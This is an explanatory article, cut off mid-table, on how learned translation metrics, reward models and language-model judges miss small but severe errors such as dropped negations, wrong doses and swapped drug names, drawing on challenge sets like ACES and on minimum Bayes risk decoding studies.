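# Learned evaluators that miss small but severe errors such as negations and wrong numbers

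## Learned evaluators and what counts as a small but severe error

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or judges text in place of a person. Developers use these evaluators to compare translation systems, decide which machine-written texts to release without human review, and train language models. On ordinary text, their scores follow human ratings well enough to be useful. But many barely lower the score when a text contains a small error that seriously changes its meaning, such as a missing "not" or an extra zero in a dose.

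An invented example is an instruction for a patient taking hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure. Dizziness can mean that the pressure has fallen too far.

| Version | Text | Change on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Take 25 mg of hydralazine twice a day. Do not take the next dose if you feel dizzy. | none |
| Negation dropped | Take 25 mg of hydralazine twice a day. Do take the next dose if you feel dizzy. | four characters, with the space |
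| Dose changed | Take 250 mg of hydralazine twice a day. Do not take the next dose if you feel dizzy. | one character |
| Drug swapped | Take 25 mg of hydroxyzine twice a day. Do not take the next dose if you feel dizzy. | three letters |
| Clumsy paraphrase | Hydralazine, 25 mg, you take two times in the day. When it happens that you feel dizzy, the dose coming next is one to leave out. | half of the 26 words are new, and most of the rest have moved |

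No corruption changes more than four of the correct version's 83 characters. A patient who follows the second version takes more of the drug just when the pressure may already be too low. The third version multiplies the dose by ten. The fourth substitutes hydroxyzine, a sedating antihistamine, which makes the patient drowsy and leaves the blood pressure untreated. The paraphrase is awkward, but a patient who follows it does everything right. An evaluator that measured only distance from the correct wording would rank this harmless version last.

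### Three kinds of evaluator

A neural metric is a model trained to predict how people would rate a text, usually a translation or a summary. COMET-22, a typical example, takes the original text, the machine's translation and a human translation, and returns a single score (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Its developers took a multilingual language model and trained it further on human quality ratings, most of them from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). A related model, COMETKiwi, does not need a human translation, so it can score texts that have none. Researchers use these scores to choose between systems, and companies use them in large commercial translation workflows.

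A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. It learns from comparisons in which a person or an AI system has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the most common set-up, the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a rater would choose the first answer over the second, so training raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, or sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score. A preference label alone does not record why an answer lost, so an answer rejected for a wrong dose gets the same label as one rejected for its tone.

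A judge is a language model prompted to grade, compare or find errors in text. It may have had no special training for the job. Garland and Berger (2026) built *Pterodactyl* to sort translations and clean data. It consists of an ordinary commercial model (OpenAI's gpt-5.4, with reasoning switched off) and a carefully chosen prompt. The model must give a quality score to each segment (a short stretch of text), but it does not have to name any error or justify the score. To save money, the developers send up to 20 segments at once. Other judges use a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, uses one of these, TransRubric, to measure the models' quality.

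The categories of evaluator overlap. Some of the newer neural metrics that Lavie and colleagues tested are large language models further trained on ratings.

### How to test one

Suppose a doctor wrote the instruction in Spanish and a machine translated it into English. The Spanish text is the source, the material that the output must be faithful to. A professional translator's English version is a reference, a trusted example of a good output. The correct instruction and the 250 mg version form a minimal pair, a right text and a wrong one that differ in one controlled respect. Two hundred such pairs, each with a changed dose, would make a challenge set, a test collection built to probe chosen error types rather than to represent ordinary text.

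Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator scores the right text above the wrong one. An evaluator that does so for 180 of the 200 dose pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 90%. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) tested COMETKiwi this way on 1,850 English sentences, each paired with a correct Greek translation and a minimally altered wrong one. Counting ties as failures, they found that COMETKiwi got 94.49% of the pairs right but did markedly worse on dates and times.

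Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. An evaluator that gives the correct instruction 0.84 and the incorrect 250 mg version 0.83 ranks the pair correctly, but a filter that passes everything above 0.80 will still send both to the patient.

The main measure for evaluators that flag errors rather than rank texts is recall, the share of real errors they flag. If 50 instructions contain a wrong dose and a judge flags 35 of them, its recall is 70%. A false alarm is a flag for a kind of error the text does not contain, such as a wrong-dose flag on the clumsy paraphrase. Recall is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, because a judge that flags every text has a recall of 100%.

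Most evaluators are instead validated by how well they correlate with human ratings on ordinary machine output. The 2026 competition for translation evaluators (WMT, 2026) ranks systems that predict quality scores by how closely those scores correlate with human ones, both for single segments and for whole translation systems. TransRubric was validated on the same task. The term "pairwise accuracy" can also mislead. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports it alongside rank correlation, but its pairs are ordinary translations of differing quality, so a good result there is no evidence that an evaluator catches dropped negations. An evaluator can correlate well with human ratings and still miss rare, severe errors, as much for arithmetic reasons as for linguistic ones.

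That gap is starting to matter more. In 2026, WMT added a task in which evaluators must identify error-free segments that people can publish "without further human intervention". It scores entrants by how well their yes-or-no labels match human labels, without accounting for harm. Passing a segment with a minor slip therefore lowers an entrant's score as much as passing one with a reversed instruction, provided that the human label counts both as errors.

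### Size, rarity and harm

From here on, a small but severe error means one that changes few characters but changes what a reader would believe or do. Such an error need not be rare. An error's size, frequency and potential harm are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse.

The clearest account of harm comes from research on "critical errors" in translation. In *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, Al Sharou and Specia (2022) define these as drastic departures from the source, whatever their size, that can mislead and may have consequences for health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or money. In one of their cases, a machine translated the Arabic for "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police then arrested the Palestinian worker who had posted it. That error was severe but not subtle, since the two phrases have nothing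 in common.

Many visible errors do no harm. In *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia gives professional translators annotation guidelines that class changing "8am" to "8pm" as a critical error, along with replacing "possibly" with "with certainty". The guidelines do not class awkward style, bad grammar ("They was expecting a report") or "new phone" for "new smartphone" as critical. They also exclude changing "0 Celsius" to "32 Fahrenheit", since the number and unit both change but the temperature is the same.

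Severe errors are not necessarily rare. Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) point out in *SALTED* that wrong numbers, wrong units and dropped content turn up rarely and unpredictably in neural translation, and that average quality scores are insensitive to them. This is a fair description of good systems working between well-served languages, but it doesn't hold everywhere. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* compared AI and professional translations of hospital discharge instructions, using 148 sections per language. In Spanish, 7% of sections had a clinically impactful error, whether AI or a professional translated them. In Somali, 92% of the AI-translated sections had one, compared with 13% of the professionally translated sections.

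Other studies of discharge instructions report intermediate or lower error rates. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites work in which up to 6% of machine-translated Russian instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found no harmful errors from ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. How often an evaluator will encounter a severe error therefore depends heavily on the language and the translation system, and results from one language pair are a poor guide to another.

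People do not fully agree about harm either, which limits how well any evaluator can match them. Al Sharou and Specia had three translators for each of three language pairs mark critical errors in machine translations of the same 100 English sentences. Average agreement on whether a translation contained a critical error ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the type of error was only 0.42 to 0.62 on a related measure. Actual agreement may be lower, because the researchers picked the sentences by hand, half of them for features that are hard for machines, such as misspellings and abbreviations, and two of the Chinese annotators may have worked together.

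The categories themselves probably cause part of the difficulty with types. Some describe the form of an error, such as a wrong number, while one describes a consequence, a risk to health or safety. The missing "not" in the hydralazine instruction fits both kinds. The list below therefore sorts errors only by form, and whether each one is harmful is a separate question.

| Error type | Right | Wrong |
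|---|---|---|
| Negation and polarity | Do not take the next dose | Do take the next dose |
| Numbers and units | 25 mg | 250 mg, or 25 g |
| Entities (people, places, products, drugs) | hydralazine | hydroxyzine |
| Dates and times | Come back on 3 May | Come back on 8 May |
| Modality (how strongly a text permits, requires or asserts) | You may stop after a week | You must stop after a week |
| Laterality (which side of the body) | Surgery on the left knee | Surgery on the right knee |
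| Omission of a decisive fact | The full instruction | The same text without its second sentence |

Al Sharou and Specia's taxonomy covers most of these errors. It has no separate category for laterality errors, which would have to go under wrong instructions or "other". The error in the last row is small only in a loose sense, because a whole sentence is missing. But the remaining text is fluent and accurate, so a reader who sees only the output cannot tell that anything was left out.

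### Early tests

Researchers tested translation systems systematically for these errors before applying the same tests to evaluators. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (published in 2017), relied on the ability of neural translation models to assign a probability to any translation, including one they would never produce. Sennrich wrote rules that put a single error into each of a set of human translations from English into German, producing about 97,000 minimal pairs. To reverse a sentence's polarity, the rules deleted or inserted "nicht" (not), swapped "ein" (a) with "kein" (no), or added or removed the prefix "un-". A model passed a pair if it gave the human translation the higher probability.

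The four systems in the study passed 98% to 99% of the pairs in which the wrong version had an extra negation, but only 88% to 93% of those in which it had lost one. Lost negation was the hardest error for the strongest system. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (Popescu-Belis, 2019) reviews a study that found the same problem in real output, where neural systems sometimes left negations untranslated, an omission that users find hard to spot.

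Later translation models did better. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) tested newer models on Sennrich's negation pairs, and the best design passed between 93.2% and 99.8%, depending on how the rule had altered the sentence. Deleted negations were still harder to catch than inserted ones. On a new English–Chinese set, the same design passed 99.0% of pairs with an inserted negation and 92.1% of pairs with a deleted one.

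For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 English sentences, each testing one known difficulty in translating into French, and had three bilingual people judge whether each system handled the difficulty correctly. The results bore little relation to scores on BLEU, the standard automatic metric of the time, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. One system's 2.3-point BLEU lead over another came with a 1% gain on the challenge set, while a 0.4-point lead came with a 21% gain. Isabelle and colleagues saw the method as a supplement to tests on randomly chosen text, which are still needed to predict performance on new material.

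They also objected that a model's ranking of the two fixed sentences in each of Sennrich's pairs may not show whether it would make the error in its own output. This is a good objection to tests of translation models, but it is much weaker for tests of evaluators, which only score texts that someone else wrote. It is still unclear whether errors inserted by rule resemble the ones that machines make.

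Sennrich had already suspected that string-matching metrics were especially poor at detecting reversed polarity. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, looked for this effect by ranking the systems entered at WMT in 2018 and 2019 by human scores and by three metrics (BLEU, chrF++ and METEOR), once on sentences with negation and once on sentences without. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For Chinese into English in 2018, agreement between BLEU and human rankings was 0.80 on sentences without negation and 0.47 on sentences with it. For Russian into English, it fell from 0.79 to 0.64. In most directions agreement dropped or changed little, but for English into Turkish it rose from 0.57 to 0.79.

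This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Only 10% to 20% of the source sentences contained a negation, and a ranking based on fewer sentences is noisier, which would lower tau even if the metrics handled "not" well. The study also covers only older metrics, which mainly match words or characters against a reference. Their weakness follows from this design. Without its "not", the hydralazine instruction still has 17 of its original 18 words, while the correct paraphrase has lost many of them and scattered the rest. Neural metrics, which the study did not test, were supposed to fix this by comparing meanings instead of strings.

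## Translation metrics tested on paired and natural errors

Neural metrics handle small but severe errors better than string matching does, but how much better depends on the test's design. The largest paired test is ACES (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a challenge set with 36,476 examples covering 68 error types and 146 language pairs. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues) uses it to compare 47 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 WMT competitions.

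### How ACES works

Each ACES item has a source, a reference and two translations, one of which contains the error being tested. A metric passes if it scores the better translation higher, and a tie counts as a failure. In one of Amrhein and colleagues' examples, the manager in the German source fires "die Bäckerin", a female baker. The reference is "The manager fired the baker", and the two translations have "the female baker" and "the male baker". Both fit the reference, so a metric must use the source to choose reliably between them.

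The better translation may have faults of its own, as real translations do. The researchers generated many of the sets automatically from existing collections, largely of Wikipedia text. They kept easy items so that later tests would show whether a newer metric had become worse at something its predecessors could do. About two thirds of the examples are mistranslations of some kind. No set deals specifically with dropped negations, but the closest are sets of antonyms and of sentences that contradict the source.

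To score a metric on one error type, Moghe and colleagues subtract the failures from the passes and divide by the total. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0.5 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 75%. They also combine the ten main categories into a single figure:

ACES-Score = 5 × (addition + omission + mistranslation + overtranslation + undertranslation) + untranslated + do-not-translate + real-world knowledge + wrong language + 0.1 × punctuation

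The best metric in 2023, KG-BERTScore, scored 18.0 out of a possible 29.1. The weights of 5, 1 and 0.1 come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which people mark each error's location, type and severity.

However, the weights don't closely match the harm an error could cause. Moghe and colleagues class antonyms under real-world knowledge, which has a weight of 1 because they did not expect metrics to have such knowledge and did not want to penalise them for lacking it. Overtranslation, such as "BMW" for "car", has a weight of 5, although a patient who reads "increase the dose" instead of "reduce the dose" is in more danger than someone who reads "BMW" instead of "car". The researchers advise against drawing conclusions from the ACES-Score alone. For instance, the string-matching metric chrF scored above 0.6 in six of the ten categories but has an ACES-Score of only 3.7,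 because it failed badly in two of the heavily weighted ones.

### Numbers and names at three levels of difficulty

At WMT 2021, the organisers changed only a number in a translation and checked whether metrics scored the altered version lower. Most neural metrics performed well. Moghe and colleagues thought this set-up too simple and built a three-level test of numbers and names covering 42 language pairs. In the invented example below, the eight-word reference is "Take 25 mg of hydralazine twice a day".

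| Level | Right translation | Wrong translation | Reference words kept (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hydralazine should be taken two times daily, each dose being 25 mg. | Hydralazine should be taken two times daily, each dose being 250 mg. | 3 / 2 |
| Middle | Take 25 mg of hydralazine two times a day. | Take 250 mg of hydralazine twice a day. | 7 / 7 |
| Hard | Hydralazine should be taken two times daily, each dose being 25 mg. | Take 250 mg of hydralazine twice a day. | 3 / 7 |

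The easy level reproduces the 2021 test. The two translations are identical except for the dose, and because "25" also appears in the reference, even counting shared words gives the correct one a higher score. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that the metric penalises a tenfold dose as heavily as it should.

At the hard level, the wrong translation is the reference itself with one digit added, while the right one is a free rewording. Word overlap now favors the wrong translation. To pass, a metric has to penalize the added digit more than a whole sentence of harmless rephrasing. This test is also closer to how people use metrics, since translations from two different systems usually differ in many harmless ways. The 2021 result and the poorer results on ACES are compatible because the metrics could detect a changed number when nothing else had changed, but many could not when the wording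 also varied.

The sets for dates and units contain the same trap. Where the reference has "November", the right translation has "Nov." and the wrong one "August". Where it has "100 feet", the right translation has "30.5 metres" and the wrong one has either "100 metres" or "30.5 feet", each of which keeps half of the reference expression. The modality set uses machine translations in which, for example, "might" was replaced with "will".

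### Results by kind of metric

In their main results, Moghe and colleagues group wrong numbers, names, dates and units with nonsense words under "hallucination". They put modality in a mixed group that includes overliteral idioms and ambiguous wording. The table gives their 2023 results for the relevant groups, converted into average pairwise accuracy. "Trained" means trained on human ratings or error annotations.

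| Evaluator | How it works | Numbers, names, dates, units, nonsense words | Modality, idioms, ambiguity and others | Antonyms and other real-world knowledge | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | word overlap | 29% | 38% | 12% | 71% |
| chrF | character overlap | 43% | 58% | 35% | 89% |
| BERTScore | similarity of word vectors, untrained | 47% | 68% | 52% | 88% |
| COMET-22 | trained, with reference | 56% | 69% | 69% | 91% |
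| XCOMET-XL | trained, also marks errors | 74% | 76% | 79% | 77% |
| MetricX-23-c | trained, with reference | 88% | 74% | 89% | 90% |
| COMETKiwi | trained, no reference | 73% | 79% | 79% | 96% |
| MetricX-23-QE-c | trained, no reference | 83% | 87% | 88% | 83% |
| GEMBA-MQM | prompted GPT model, no reference | 65% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| Random scores | baseline | 44% | 44% | 38% | 44% |

On numbers, names, dates and units, BLEU did much worse than random scores, as expected, because the wrong translation is so often a near-copy of the reference. BERTScore was hardly better than chance even though it compares vectors from a language model instead of strings, so a neural representation of meaning is not enough by itself. Training on human judgements helped a good deal, and the best metric got 88% of these pairs right. In the other 12%, the text with the error scored at least as high as the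 correct one.

The kind of training data may matter too. In 2022, two sizes of MetricX each had a version trained on overall quality ratings and another trained on MQM annotations. On this group, the MQM versions got 84% and 86% of pairs right, against 75% and 77% for the versions trained on ratings. The ratings and annotations came from different years, so the kind of data may not explain the whole difference. The MQM versions were also much worse at detecting added content.

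Metrics that don't use a reference did surprisingly well. Moghe and colleagues explain that many of their test sets make the reference useless or misleading, which can't harm these metrics. Even so, COMETKiwi's 73% is far below the 94% that Kalogeros and colleagues found on their Greek minimal pairs. Those pairs resemble the easy level of the number test, whereas the wrong translation in ACES is often an altered human reference compared with a paraphrase. The altered reference's more natural wording may offset the penalty for its error.

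Most metrics detected omissions more easily, but the omissions in ACES are whole phrases. In one example, a translation leaves out "to interesting cities on the Danube", which is a much larger omission than a missing "not".

Small differences between rows mean little. Unchanged metrics gave different results in 2022 and 2023 on about 7% of the examples, perhaps because the organisers processed quotation marks differently. COMET-22 scored 73% on the first group in 2022 and 56% in 2023.

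The early language-model judges were worse than nearly all the neural metrics. Moghe and colleagues prompted three models to score each translation from 0 to 100. The best, GEMBA-DA, used an OpenAI model that predates GPT-4. With a reference translation, its ACES-Score was −0.02, better than BLEU's −2.7 but worse than chrF's 3.7. Two small open models scored −13.2 and −16.9, below both string-matching metrics. Without the reference, GEMBA-DA fell to −12.0.

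Ties account for some of this, because GEMBA-DA gave only seven different scores across the entire set and so often scored the right and wrong translations the same. A tie is a failure for a filter, since both texts pass or neither does, but it is weaker evidence that the model could not tell them apart. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a GPT model to list errors and their severity instead of choosing a number, scored 6.4 in 2023 and 8.8 when Moghe and colleagues ran it again with severity weights. All these judges are several generations old, and newer ones are much better at finding severe errors.

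### How far the score falls

Two other challenge sets provide evidence on how far a metric's score drops when a translation contains an error, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. SMAUG has fewer than 1,000 examples, covering five kinds of critical error in translations between English and Portuguese and from Spanish into English. It reports the average gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect translations, but only for pairs where the metric scored the correct one higher. A metric that failed most pairs could therefore still show a large average gap.

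DEMETR has about 31,000 examples, all translations into English from ten languages, with 35 kinds of alteration. People checked every example, which is not true of ACES. DEMETR grades each kind of alteration, rather than each example, as minor, major or critical, so an error has the same grade in a recipe as in a prescription. As with ACES, results varied widely between error types, and often no metric was clearly best.

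Moghe and colleagues adapted SMAUG's measure by counting every pair, including those in which the wrong translation scored higher. To compare metrics, they divided each score gap by the metric's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its scores at WMT. For BLEURT-20, an older neural metric, the average gap was 1.74 when a sentence was left untranslated, 0.32 for punctuation errors, 0.20 for mistranslations and 0.06 for errors of real-world knowledge, the category that includes antonyms. On average, punctuation errors therefore lowered the score more than errors in the last two categories did. However, some punctuation changes also affect meaning, and the last two averages are pulled down by pairs in which the wrong translation scored higher.

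Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found a similar imbalance in newer metrics. For *REBEAL*, they kept the translation fixed and put errors into the reference, using 705 segments in each of three directions, from English into German, Chinese and Korean. The XCOMET-XXL score fell by an average of 0.214 with typing errors in 30% of the reference, and by 0.073 with a single flipped negation. For MetricX-24-XXL, the falls were 6.19 and 1.16. If the negation falls were smaller because the metrics rightly relied on the source over a faulty reference, typing errors should not have lowered the scores much either. Both metrics still scored the translation higher against the correct reference in more than 90% of the negation cases.

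Kim and colleagues' most striking result concerns names, but it needs more caution. When the reference contained a wrong name, XCOMET-XXL scored the translation higher than before in 27% of segments, and MetricX-24-XXL in 23%. Where the fewest names had changed, the figures rose to 38% and 30%. They conclude that no metric detects the error.

But chrF, which measures only overlap, rose by 43 points out of 100 on average, and rose most where the fewest names had changed. Swapping a name cannot add that much overlap. GPT-5.5 wrote the references with the swapped names, and the rest of their wording was probably closer to the translation than that of the correct references. If so, the test resembles the hard level of ACES, and the metrics' failures reflect their reliance on shared wording as well as their weakness on names.

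Reference translations often contain errors themselves. Kim and colleagues examined the nine language-pair datasets from WMT's 2022–2024 campaigns in which annotators had also marked errors in the references. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error. In 2024, the best translation system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs. An evaluator that lowers a translation's score for differing from the reference may therefore penalize a correct translation when the reference is wrong.

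Another test used natural errors. It took 288 English–German segments with an error-free translation and scored each against a second human translation as the reference. chrF's correlation with human scores was 0.14 where the reference was sound and −0.16 where it was flawed. MetricX-24-XXL hardly changed, going from 0.26 to 0.24. XCOMET-XXL fell from 0.32 to 0.25, but COMETKiwi-XXL, which does not use the reference, fell just as much, so the segments with flawed references were probably harder to judge for other reasons.

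### Locating errors that systems really make

The metrics ranked differently on natural errors. At WMT in 2025, chrF, BERTScore and a similar metric, YiSi-1, ranked highest at scoring individual segments, ahead of all the trained metrics and language-model judges. Lavie and colleagues describe the result as surprising and could not fully explain it. On ACES, chrF and BERTScore were close to chance on wrong numbers, names, dates and units. A developer who chose a metric by its agreement with human scores in 2025 could easily have picked one that can barely detect a changed dose.

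A harder test is to locate the errors. Moghe and colleagues created SPAN-ACES by marking the exact position of every planted error in ACES. They measured F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), and counted a flag only if it matched the marked words exactly. An adapted version of COMET-22 reached 26.9%. XCOMET-XL and GEMBA-MQM, both designed to mark errors, reached 10.6% and 8.7%.

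The 2025 WMT competition used errors from about 20 real translation systems per language pair and measured F1 by character. In the organisers' example, "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" If a human annotator marks only "Spanish", as a major error, and an evaluator marks "speak Spanish" as a major error, the evaluator has found all seven of the annotator's characters but flagged six others, for an F1 of 70%. If the evaluator instead calls the error minor, the matching characters count for half and F1 drops to 35%.

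The measure gives little weight to small errors. If a translation contains an awkward clause of 40 characters and also "250" in place of "25", an evaluator that finds only the awkward clause has an F1 of 0.96. A dropped word is even harder to mark, because the translation has no characters where the word should be. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four language models with human annotators on the 2025 data. For missing text, F1 was only 0.20 between two people and 0.07 to 0.15 between models and people.

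Almaghout and colleagues report that the best systems in the competition for locating errors all used language models and reached a character-level F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. The size of this gap depends on how one calculates it.

F1 can be averaged over segments, which is known as macro-F1, or calculated from all the errors pooled together. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) warn that macro-F1 can make an evaluator with low recall look better than it is. For example, if nine segments have one error each and a tenth has eleven, an evaluator that finds only the nine single errors and raises no false alarms has a macro-F1 of 90%. Pooling the errors gives a recall of 45% and an F1 of 62%.

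Popov and colleagues pooled the errors and counted any overlap between two marked passages as a match. On samples of the 2025 data, a second human annotator scored an F1 of 27% for Czech–German, 23% for English–Italian and 17% for English–Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using a prompt the researchers had developed, scored 28%, 19% and 18%. On this measure, the human advantage disappeared for Czech–German and English–Chinese.

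The English-to-Egyptian Arabic pair probably widened the gap in the competition. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of its translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety. Human annotators treated each of these as a complete failure and so agreed almost perfectly, while the four language models gave them high scores despite an explicit instruction to score them zero. The models did fail here, but they repeated one conspicuous mistake many times.

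The human annotations are also incomplete. When Popov and colleagues compared ordinary WMT annotations with those of professional linguists on English–Russian translations, the WMT annotators found only 12% of the errors the linguists marked, and 27% of the severe ones. An evaluator that flags a real error the annotator missed loses points for a false alarm. The low scores from 2025 show that evaluators and annotators mark different things, but they are poor evidence of how many dangerous errors the evaluators miss.

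### What judges find in 2026

For its 2026 competition, WMT made locating errors the first task and replaced independent human references with post-edited machine translations or synthetic ones. Other teams could again submit challenge sets of up to a million tokens, which WMT sent to every entrant for scoring. The organisers' findings, which *Hy-MT3* cites, are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". This conclusion is about translation quality in general, and the studies by Almaghout and Popov and their colleagues are more direct evidence on severe errors.

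Almaghout and colleagues measured how well Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B agreed with people on where major and minor errors occur. They scored agreement with F1, counting passages as a match if they overlapped and had the same severity.

| Data | Severity | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023 | Major | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| WMT 2023 | Minor | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
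| WMT 2025 | Major | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.22 |
| WMT 2025 | Minor | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.16 |

In both years, models agreed with people better on major errors than on minor ones, but people also agreed with each other better on major errors. In the 2023 data, the best models nearly matched human agreement on major errors but reached only about half of it on minor ones. In the 2025 data, they reached roughly two thirds of human agreement on both. A third collection, with 70 language pairs, supports the 2023 pattern. There, most models agreed with people on the number of major errors in a segment at least as well as people agreed with each other, but did significantly worse on minor errors.

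This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use judges to catch dangerous errors, but it isn't conclusive. The figures combine subtle errors, such as a missing "not", with obvious ones, such as a paragraph of nonsense, which any judge should notice.

Popov and colleagues measured recall of severe errors directly. They took 300 English texts from WMT, each with two Russian translations, and had three professional linguists mark the errors on a five-point severity scale, where levels 4 and 5 counted as severe. They then scored each evaluator, and the third linguist, against the other two linguists. Precision is the share of errors an evaluator flagged as severe that matched a severe error.

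| Annotator or evaluator | Recall of severe errors | Precision of severe flags |
|---|---|---|
| Third professional linguist | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Untrained bilingual annotators, seeing both translations | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| WMT annotators | 26.6% | 62.8% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with the older GEMBA-MQM prompt | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with the new prompt | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| Three models, with a fourth call to merge their reports | 82.0% | 70.6% |

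With the new prompt, GPT-5.4 found more of the severe errors than a professional linguist did, at similar precision. A version that combined GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on both measures. It cost about $1,720 for 10,000 segments, compared with $48,920 for one pass by a professional.

The prompt mattered as much as the model. The new prompt contains brief instructions and two worked examples that several linguists annotated together. With the slightly older GPT-5.2, adding the two examples raised recall of severe errors from 46% to 65%. Using examples from ordinary WMT annotations instead made the model slightly worse at finding errors overall. A team that uses a strong model with an old prompt could therefore miss more than half of the severe errors.

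The method also worked in other languages, but with more false alarms. For English into Italian, GPT-5.4 found 74% of the major errors, twice the share that a second annotator found. However, only 12% of its flags matched a marked error. Some of the others were probably real errors that the annotators had overlooked.

These recall figures also rest on a looser criterion than a safety filter would need. Popov and colleagues counted a severe error as found if the evaluator's flag overlapped it by a single character, whatever severity the evaluator assigned. When they also required the right severity, they found that both the models and the linguists under-rated many major errors. A filter that holds back only translations with a severe flag would therefore let through some in which the evaluator had flagged a wrong dose but rated it minor.

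## Letting an optimiser find the errors a metric tolerates

A challenge set contains only the errors that someone thought to include. Another way to test a metric is to use it to select the best of many translations of the same sentence, then check the selected translations for errors. Developers already use metrics this way to improve translation systems, so the results are also relevant to those systems.

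### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation model gives a probability to every possible next word. The usual way to get a translation out of it, beam search, looks for a sentence with a high overall probability. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks instead for the translation that agrees best with everything else the model might have written:

1. Sample 100 translations of the sentence, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities.
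2. Score every translation with the metric, using each of the 100 in turn as the reference.
3. Average each translation's scores and keep the one with the highest average.

As a formula:

y* = the h in C that maximises (1/|S|) × Σ u(x, h, s), summed over every s in S

Here x is the source, C is the set of candidates, S is the set of translations that stand in for references, and u is the metric. In the procedure above, C and S are the same 100 samples, so the metric produces 10,000 scores for each source sentence.

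This exposes a metric's weaknesses. Suppose that 90 of the 100 samples give the correct hydralazine dose of 25 mg, 10 give it as 250 mg, and the metric deducts p points whenever two doses differ. A candidate with the right dose differs from 10 samples and loses 0.1p on average, while one with the wrong dose differs from 90 and loses 0.9p. The wrong-dose candidate is therefore chosen over the other whenever its wording scores more than 0.8p higher. This almost never happens if p is large, but if p is 0.05, an advantage of just over 0.04 in wording is enough.

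Researchers can also use different metrics to select from the same samples. If one metric's selections contain more wrong numbers than another's, the translation model can't be the cause of the difference.

### Wrong numbers in COMET's choices

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) were the first to use the method this way on COMET, in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained their own translation models between German and English, sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 sentences per direction, and read through the translations that different metrics selected.

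In one German source sentence, Green left a band in 1970, just three years after it was founded. The string-matching metric chrF++ selected a translation with the right year but a clumsy opening, "Already three years after the foundation". COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980", which reads better but is wrong by a decade. In several such cases, COMET selected a translation with the wrong number even though most of the samples had the correct one.

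To count these errors, Amrhein and Sennrich automatically matched the numbers in each selected translation against the source, then checked every mismatch by hand. The table shows the share of numbers that this check confirmed were wrong, with both translation directions combined. It also shows the F1 score of the automatic match, in per cent, for the run in which they selected translations by comparing them with the samples and for a second run in which they selected the sample closest to two human translations.

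| Metric used to select | Numbers really wrong | Match, German to English (samples / human references) | Match, English to German (samples / human references) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 / 90.8 | 91.4 / 92.1 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 / 91.9 | 93.4 / 93.6 |
| COMET, 2020 model, trained on overall ratings | 7.2% | 90.3 / 90.8 | 89.1 / 88.8 |
| COMET, 2021 model, trained on MQM annotations | 16.6% | 82.4 / 91.4 | 77.1 / 86.0 |

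The 16.6% figure is the most striking but the least secure. With human references, the 2021 model's match improved by about nine points in both directions, so much of the problem came from using rough machine samples as references, which the model wasn't designed for. For translation into English, the four metrics then ended up within about a point of each other. The firmer result is for translation into German, where both COMET models still did clearly worse than the string-matching metrics.

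The evidence on names is more mixed. Into German, people's names matched the reference less often in translations chosen with the 2020 model than in those chosen with BLEU (54% against 62%), but into English the rate was 65% for both. The measure is also crude, since it counts any difference in spelling as a mismatch, and even a second human translation reached only 74% to 78%. Amrhein and Sennrich saw some cases of reversed polarity while reading the translations but did not count them.

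### The cost of one digit

They then measured p more or less directly. They took a human translation, made one small change, and recorded how far its average score against the same 100 samples fell. For comparison, they made the same kinds of change to ordinary nouns. These are the average falls from German to English for the 2020 model:

| Change | Scored against | Number | Name | Ordinary noun |
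|---|---|---|---|---|
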